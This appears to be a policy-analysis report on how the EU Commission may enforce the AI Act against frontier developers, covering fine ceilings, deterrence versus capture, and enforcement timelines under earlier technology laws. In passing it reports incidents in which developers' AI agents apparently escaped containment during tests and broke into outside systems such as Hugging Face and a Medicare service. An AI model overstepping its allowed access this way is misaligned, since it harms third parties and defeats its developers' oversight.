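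For companies of this size, the AI Act caps *F* at 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year. Christoph gives a lower cap of 1% for a company that refuses to supply information or access to a model, but this appears to be a mistake, because ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* applies the 3% cap to those cases too.

Anthropic's revenue was $4.585 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, so a fine based on that year's revenue could not exceed about $138 million. Revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and a reported $16.8 billion in the third quarter, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss*. If the fourth quarter matches the third, 2026 revenue will be about $50 billion and the maximum fine will rise to about $1.5 billion.

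In competition cases, "preceding" means the year before the Commission's decision. If the same rule applies under the AI Act, a fine imposed in 2027 would have the higher ceiling even for a breach in 2026.

Suppose that Anthropic could release a model a month early by skipping part of a required risk assessment, and that this raised its revenue that month by 10%. At the third quarter's pace, it would take in an extra $560 million. After computing and infrastructure costs, which were about 55% of revenue in the first half of the year, it might keep about $250 million. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has done this. The table shows how likely a maximum fine would have to be to deter gains of different sizes.

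| Gain from breaking the rule | Ceiling of $138 million (2025 turnover) | Ceiling of about $1.5 billion (estimated 2026 turnover) |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 36% | 3% |
| $250 million | Even a certain fine is too small | 17% |
| $1 billion | Even a certain fine is too small | 67% |
| $2 billion | Even a certain fine is too small | Even a certain fine is too small |

Press reports put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at about $13 billion, which gives a maximum fine of roughly $390 million. Offsetting a gain of $250 million would then require a 64% chance of the maximum fine. The maximum would also be higher for a fine in 2027.

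A fine would require the Commission to detect the breach, decide to punish it and win in court. If the chances of these were 50%, 50% and 70%, the probability of a fine would be 17.5%, just above the 17% needed to deter the $250 million gain. But Article 101 requires fines to be proportionate, so the Commission would probably save the maximum for the worst cases. If the fine were half the maximum, the probability would have to be 33% to deter the same gain.

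A larger company can be fined more. Christoph calculates that 3% of the turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent, would exceed €9 billion. If the Commission could count the whole group's turnover, including advertising, a less than 3% chance of that fine would deter the same $250 million gain.

Losing the European market could be worse for Anthropic than a fine. If a fifth of its sales were in the EU, it would lose about $37 million in revenue a day at its third-quarter pace, and after six weeks the lost revenue would equal the maximum fine. But developers may think they are very unlikely to be forced off the market. Daniel Nagin's *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a review of research on crime, found that the certainty of being caught deters people much more than the severity of the punishment. If companies behave similarly, a regulator that often imposes moderate fines could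 deter them more than one with a huge penalty that nobody expects it to use.

### Did the companies warn the Commission because of the law?

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before they told the public, officials confirmed to Reuters in remarks carried by the Financial Express. The European Parliament apparently got no such warning. Brando Benifei complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*.

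The timing is consistent with deterrence, because the Commission was about to gain the power to impose fines. The AI Act had also required reports of serious incidents since August 2025, and the EU's code of practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

But OpenAI had other good reasons to disclose the break-in. Hugging Face had already announced it, so OpenAI's role was likely to come out. Companies often warn regulators before publishing bad news, and OpenAI had little to lose by doing so. Hiding its role from Hugging Face could have made any later lawsuit worse and alarmed the businesses that use its agents. As far as is known, no victim exposed Anthropic's three break-ins before Anthropic did, but Anthropic disclosed them after OpenAI's announcement, when every developer could expect questions about its own agents. The AI Office later found both companies'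 voluntary documents insufficient, so neither company's early warning amounted to full disclosure.

Incidents that hadn't become public are a better test. OpenAI failed to send the Commission a required report about its models' interaction with RubyGems in May, and it didn't tell Australia about the Medicare breach until four weeks after its security team had documented it. OpenAI was slow to tell either government, even though only the EU had a reporting law. Publicity explains this pattern better than the law does. However, the Commission couldn't fine anyone in May, so the RubyGems case shows only that a reporting duty achieved little when there was no penalty for breaking it.

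### Why most large developers signed the code

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice, according to Soares. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign any of it.

The code is voluntary, but the legal duties behind it are binding. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with them. Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission had said companies that didn't sign could expect more scrutiny. Christoph adds that, under the Commission's guidelines, these companies can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail.

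Without the AI Act there would have been no code to sign, so the signatures are an effect of the law. It's less clear that signing changed how the companies build their models. Before the code existed, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already published safety frameworks and made voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. European customers also want some assurance that the models they buy are legal, which would have been a reason to sign even if nobody expected a fine.

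Meta also made the Seoul commitments, so it was willing to promise safety measures with no law behind them, but it would not sign a code that the Commission would use to judge compliance. This suggests that Meta expected the code to be a real burden. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, cited "legal uncertainties" and said the code went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. If he was right, the companies that signed accepted more than the law required, which is hard to explain if they had captured the Commission. But the prospect of extra scrutiny didn't persuade Meta to sign, which counts against deterrence as an explanation.

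Critics who suspect capture point to how the EU wrote the code. 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) cites Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, on big technology companies' privileged access to the drafting. Access alone doesn't show that the companies got what they wanted.

Industry has had mixed success in delaying the AI Act. In July 2025 nearly 50 chief executives of large European companies asked for a two-year pause on parts of the Act, including rules on general-purpose models. The Commission refused at that stage, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. The EU later postponed the rules on high-risk systems, but the Commission's powers over general-purpose models started on time.

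The strongest evidence against deterrence comes from the more than 30 companies that received requests about copyright and training data in August. They had known for a year when the Commission would be able to fine them, but according to Mondaq, they still hadn't published the required summaries. Some may not have understood the rules, and others may have feared that a summary would help copyright holders sue them. They may also have expected the Commission to write to them before fining anyone, as it has so far.

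### Dialogue or early penalties?

In July 2026, researchers and civil society groups urged Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and Henna Virkkunen to make full use of the new powers over the most capable models. The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and several members of the European Parliament, according to CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia whose director also signed. The Next Web reports that they wanted the AI Office to act as soon as concerns arose.

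Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the groups had wanted to ask for early, active use of the powers before the first decisions, so that the request wouldn't look like criticism afterwards. She suggested focusing on the few companies with the most capable models, perhaps starting with cyber risks. She also warned against ignoring biological risks and loss of control just because no visible "warning shot" had occurred. The later open letter to EU leaders made a similar request, and Uuk reports that the people who wrote it thought enforcement would benefit European companies too.

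The European Commission said it wanted a "constructive dialogue" with developers. It explained that it had been holding technical talks with them since 2025, and that "in one important way, nothing changes in August" because the talks would continue and perhaps intensify.

Either side could cite Ayres and Braithwaite. On their account, the Commission is right to start with persuasion, and by sending formal requests within weeks it showed that it was willing to escalate at least one step. But persuasion works only while companies believe that harsher measures will follow, and nobody outside the Commission can yet point to a developer that suffered for refusing to cooperate. The Commission weakens the effect further by not naming the companies that receive its requests, since other developers can't learn from those cases.

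Christoph suggests that the Commission could make dialogue more credible by using its power to turn a developer's promises into binding commitments. He argues that if the talks produce only vague assurances, developers will conclude that the AI Office doesn't want a confrontation. A published commitment would let others see what the company had conceded, and it wouldn't require a long court case.

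### What would tell deterrence from capture?

Several observations could separate the two explanations, though little of the evidence exists yet.

| What to look for | If companies fear penalties | If companies have captured the regulator | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to a missed report | The regulator demands an explanation and moves towards a penalty | The regulator lets it pass | The Commission acknowledged the missing RubyGems report; no known penalty |
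| Incidents that outsiders find before the company reports them | They become rarer after August 2026 | They remain common | Too early to tell |
| The same developer's conduct in different countries | It reports sooner where it can be fined | The law makes little difference | OpenAI was slow in both the EU and Australia, but neither could fine it at the time |
| Internal records of release decisions | Staff delay or change a release to avoid a penalty | Staff treat penalties as unlikely | Not public |
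| American threats against EU enforcement | Companies comply less as a fine becomes less likely | Little changes | No clear evidence |

Internal records would be the most direct evidence, because they could show what a company planned before its lawyers mentioned the AI Act. California's lawsuit or the FTC's investigation might obtain some of these records. But a company's staff might change a plan for several reasons and write down only one.

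Comparing countries requires less access. Crenson could study U.S. Steel's influence because he had two similar towns to compare. Countries can be compared in a similar way because frontier developers sell much the same models almost everywhere. If OpenAI starts reporting incidents to the Commission within days while governments without a reporting law still wait weeks, the EU's power to fine is probably making a difference.

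The Commission's conduct will be easiest to judge when a developer misses a report due after 2 August 2026, because the company couldn't argue that the Commission had no power to fine when the report was due. A captured regulator would probably accept an apology and a promise to do better, while one that wanted other developers to report on time would at least open proceedings and name the company.

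## How quickly regulators used their powers under earlier technology laws

By early December 2026, the European Commission had been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models for four months and had not fined anyone. That isn't slow compared with earlier technology laws. Regulators had not fined a large technology company under the EU's privacy law, its two laws on digital platforms or New York City's law on automated hiring four months after they could first enforce each one. They later imposed fines of hundreds of millions of euros under all three EU laws, but there is no public record of New York City fining anyone in the more than three years it has been able to enforce its law.

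The table counts months from the day a regulator could first enforce the main duties. The GDPR rows cover only cases against large technology companies. An adverse decision is a final finding that a company broke the law, so preliminary findings don't count.

| Law and regulator | Enforceable from | First binding demand | First formal proceedings | First adverse decision | First fine | In court |
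|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, France | 25 May 2018 | Not known | 4 | 8 | 8 | Fine upheld in 2020 |
| GDPR, Ireland | 25 May 2018 | Not known | 3 | 31 | 31 | Appeals have held up the largest fines |
| Digital Services Act, Commission | 25 August 2023 | Not known; a request after 2 months was probably not binding | 4 | 27 | 27 | X's challenge pending |
| Digital Markets Act, Commission | 7 March 2024 | Less than 1 (an order to keep documents) | Less than 1 | 14 | 14 | Apple lost a case about the law's reach; Apple and Meta have challenged their fines |
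| Local Law 144, New York City | 5 July 2023 | None known after 41 | None known after 41 | None known after 41 | None known after 41 | No known case |
| AI Act, Commission | 2 August 2026 | Less than 1 | None after 4 | None after 4 | None after 4 | No case yet |

### Privacy law in France and Ireland

The national authorities that enforce the GDPR started at very different speeds. Portugal had fined a hospital €400,000 by the autumn of 2018. In January 2019 the French authority, the CNIL, fined Google €50 million for poorly explaining how it used personal data and failing to get valid consent for personalised advertising. Campaign groups had complained about Google in the week the law took effect, and the CNIL could check much of what they alleged by setting up a Google account on an Android phone and reading the screens. France's highest administrative court upheld the fine in June 2020.

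The CNIL had jurisdiction because Google's Irish subsidiary did not yet make the decisions about this data. Google gave the subsidiary that responsibility the day after the fine, in a change it had already announced, and Ireland became its main privacy regulator. Italy later lost its case against OpenAI in a similar way, because OpenAI had moved to Ireland.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the largest American technology companies because their European headquarters are in Dublin. It opened an inquiry into Facebook within three months of the GDPR taking effect, but its first decision against a large technology company came only in December 2020, when it fined Twitter €450,000 for reporting a data breach late and documenting it badly. In September 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated that 98% of the major EU cases referred to Ireland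 were still unresolved.

That same month Ireland fined WhatsApp €225 million. In May 2023 it fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States, and its fines have since passed €4 billion in total. Ireland imposed almost all of these fines after the GDPR's first three years. It has been slower to collect the money, because an Irish court must first confirm each fine and companies have appealed against the largest ones.

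Other countries also pushed Ireland to be tougher. National authorities can object to each other's draft decisions in cross-border cases, and the European Data Protection Board, which includes all of them, can settle the dispute. Ireland proposed fining WhatsApp at most €50 million and did not want to fine Meta at all in the case that ended with the €1.2 billion penalty. Under the AI Act, national governments can't make the Commission fine the developer of a general-purpose model.

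### The Commission's two platform laws

The Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act are better guides to how quickly the Commission might use its AI Act powers, because it enforces all three laws against large technology companies.

X had to comply with the Digital Services Act from 25 August 2023 (Slaughter and May, *EU opens proceedings against X for possible breaches of the DSA*, 2023). The Commission sent it a formal request for information 48 days later, on 12 October (Lacourt, *European Commission opens formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act*, 2024). The Commission said then that it might demand the information by decision if X didn't reply, so X could probably have lawfully declined the October request. Under the AI Act, the Commission sent its first requests sooner, after 22 days, and they were binding.

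The Commission opened proceedings against X on 18 December 2023 and fined it €120 million on 5 December 2025. This was the first decision that a company had broken the Digital Services Act (Pingen, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, 2026). X and Elon Musk have asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and in September 2026 the US government applied to support them (US Department of Justice, *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp*, 2026).

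Even after two years, the Commission had decided only part of the case. It fined X for its misleading blue ticks, its poor archive of advertisements and its restrictions on researchers' access to data, but not for how it managed risks and moderated content, which the Commission had also been investigating. Outsiders could see the failures that led to the fine. The Commission might also begin with visible failures under the AI Act, fining a company that hasn't published a summary of its training data and deciding only much later whether OpenAI contained its agents properly.

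The Commission's later cases under the Digital Services Act have not been much quicker. It opened its case against the online marketplace AliExpress in March 2024 and imposed the fine 28 months later, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Fines AliExpress €550million*. It began investigating Meta in April 2024 but did not accuse the company of doing too little about scam advertisements until 3 December 2026, as *Meta faces fines as EU accuses it of failing to protect Facebook* (2026) reports. The finding is preliminary, and Meta can still contest it.

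AliExpress might not know exactly what it must change until five months after it was fined. It had until 20 October to propose remedies, after which an advisory board of national regulators had a month to comment and the Commission another month to decide. According to Mondaq's *DSA Risk Assessment Failures*, the Commission reduced the fine partly because the law was new. If it gives the first AI developers the same discount, its early fines will deter them less than the AI Act's 3% ceiling suggests.

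By December 2026 the Commission had opened more than a dozen cases under the Digital Services Act, made 20 preliminary findings of a breach and fined three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. Critics call this hesitant, but the Commission says its decisions have to hold up in court and that it wants better services rather than penalties for their own sake. It had just closed another case against Meta in return for promises that included making illegal content easier to report.

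The European Commission issued its first fines under the Digital Markets Act in half the time. The Act sets rules for "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms many businesses need to reach their customers. The first gatekeepers had to comply from 7 March 2024. On 25 March the Commission opened cases against Alphabet, Apple and Meta and ordered five companies to keep documents that might be evidence. In April 2025 it fined Apple €500 million for preventing app developers from steering customers to cheaper offers elsewhere, and Meta €200 million for making users choose between paying and accepting personalised advertising.

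The Commission had a head start because the Digital Markets Act lists what gatekeepers must and must not do, and competition officials had already spent years studying some of the same conduct. Even so, not every case was fast. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million for favouring its own services in search results and for restricting app developers in its Play store. That investigation had also opened in March 2024 (Kirkwood, 2026, *The High Stakes Behind the EU's €890M Google DMA Fine*), so it took more than twice as long as Apple's.

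These intervals depend on the starting date. The Digital Markets Act took effect in May 2023, ten months before the first gatekeepers had to comply. Counted from May 2023, the first fine took two years. The AI Act's duties on model providers began a year before the Commission could enforce them. If the count starts when those duties began, developers have gone 16 months without a penalty.

Court cases take even longer than investigations. The Commission named Apple a gatekeeper in September 2023, but the General Court didn't uphold this for the App Store and the iPhone's operating system until 8 July 2026, according to Reuters' *Apple loses challenge against EU's rules over App Store, iPhone rules*. The judgment decided whether the law covered Apple's products, not the €500 million fine, and Apple could still appeal. A dispute over whether the AI Act covers OpenAI's internal tests could easily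 last as long.

### Automated hiring in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers that use software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. Each year, these employers must hire an independent auditor to check the software for racial and sex bias. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the software. The city can seek up to $1,500 per violation per day.

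*Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, describes how 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for these disclosures and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, which covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Employers largely decide for themselves whether their software does, and an outsider can't easily check.

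New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection mostly waited for complaints and received two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. In December 2025 the state comptroller, New York's chief auditor, called the department's enforcement "ineffective". His staff had called the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring software, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had also found only one problem in the 32 published bias audits it reviewed. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

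In this case, rare enforcement did not mean that companies were complying. Outsiders could tell only because a separate public body repeated the department's work. The EU's Court of Auditors could examine the AI Office in a similar way, but it would struggle to count missed incidents without access to developers' records.

The department has since become much more active. Under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, it has set up a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, and the mayor plans to add 71 posts to its staff of 450. In September 2026 it announced a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash over workers' pay. But WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), a detailed review of Levine's first ten months, mentions Local Law 144 without describing any case under it.

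### What the early months can show

The absence of an AI Act fine after four months is almost no evidence of how the Commission will eventually use its powers. The Irish regulator and New York City's department had also fined no large technology companies at that stage, and their later records differed greatly from each other.

Formal proceedings are a more useful early sign. Regulators opened them within about four months under each of the three EU laws, while New York City apparently never did. Bloomberg reports that the Commission plans to open cases against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January. If it does, the first proceedings under the AI Act will have taken between four and six months, close to the time taken under the Digital Services Act. If the Commission has opened none by the end of 2027, it will have been far slower than it was under the other laws.

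A few laws aren't enough to show how quickly regulators normally act, though. The first cases under any law are also likely to be the easiest to prove. Regulators could inspect Google's consent screens, X's blue ticks and Apple's rules for developers. A case about escaped agents will probably take longer, unless the companies offer commitments to end it.

### Investigations and model releases

A two-year investigation is a bigger problem in AI than on a social network, because the product under investigation may be replaced before it ends. X was selling blue ticks before the Digital Services Act applied to it and was still selling them when the Commission fined it. When that investigation opened, OpenAI's best general model was GPT-4 Turbo. By the time the investigation ended, OpenAI had released GPT-4o, o1, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

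The pace has not slowed since. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, GPT-5.6 in June and GPT-6 Astra in September, which is about one model every three and a half months, counting only those three. At that rate, it would release about four models during an investigation as long as Apple's 13 months, and eight during one as long as Google's 28. If the Commission opened a case in January 2027 and took between 13 and 28 months, it would reach a decision between February 2028 and May 2029.

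Some of the Commission's powers remain useful after a company has retired a model. The Commission can still fine the company for a late report or a careless risk assessment, because the fine punishes past conduct. An order about how OpenAI contains agents during tests would also remain useful, since the company will test its next models too. But ordering the withdrawal of a model would protect nobody once people have stopped using it, and the Commission may learn little about later models from finding that one model's safeguards were weak. An evaluation would therefore be most useful at the start of a case.

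The Commission has acted faster when a company was willing to make concessions. On 22 April 2024 it opened a case over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people in France and Spain for watching videos, and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself two days later. On 5 August the Commission made the company's promise to withdraw the programme from the EU legally binding. The case took 105 days, about as long as the recent gap between OpenAI's model releases. But TikTok had launched the rewards only that month and lost little by ending them, whereas a developer would fight much harder to keep its best model on sale.
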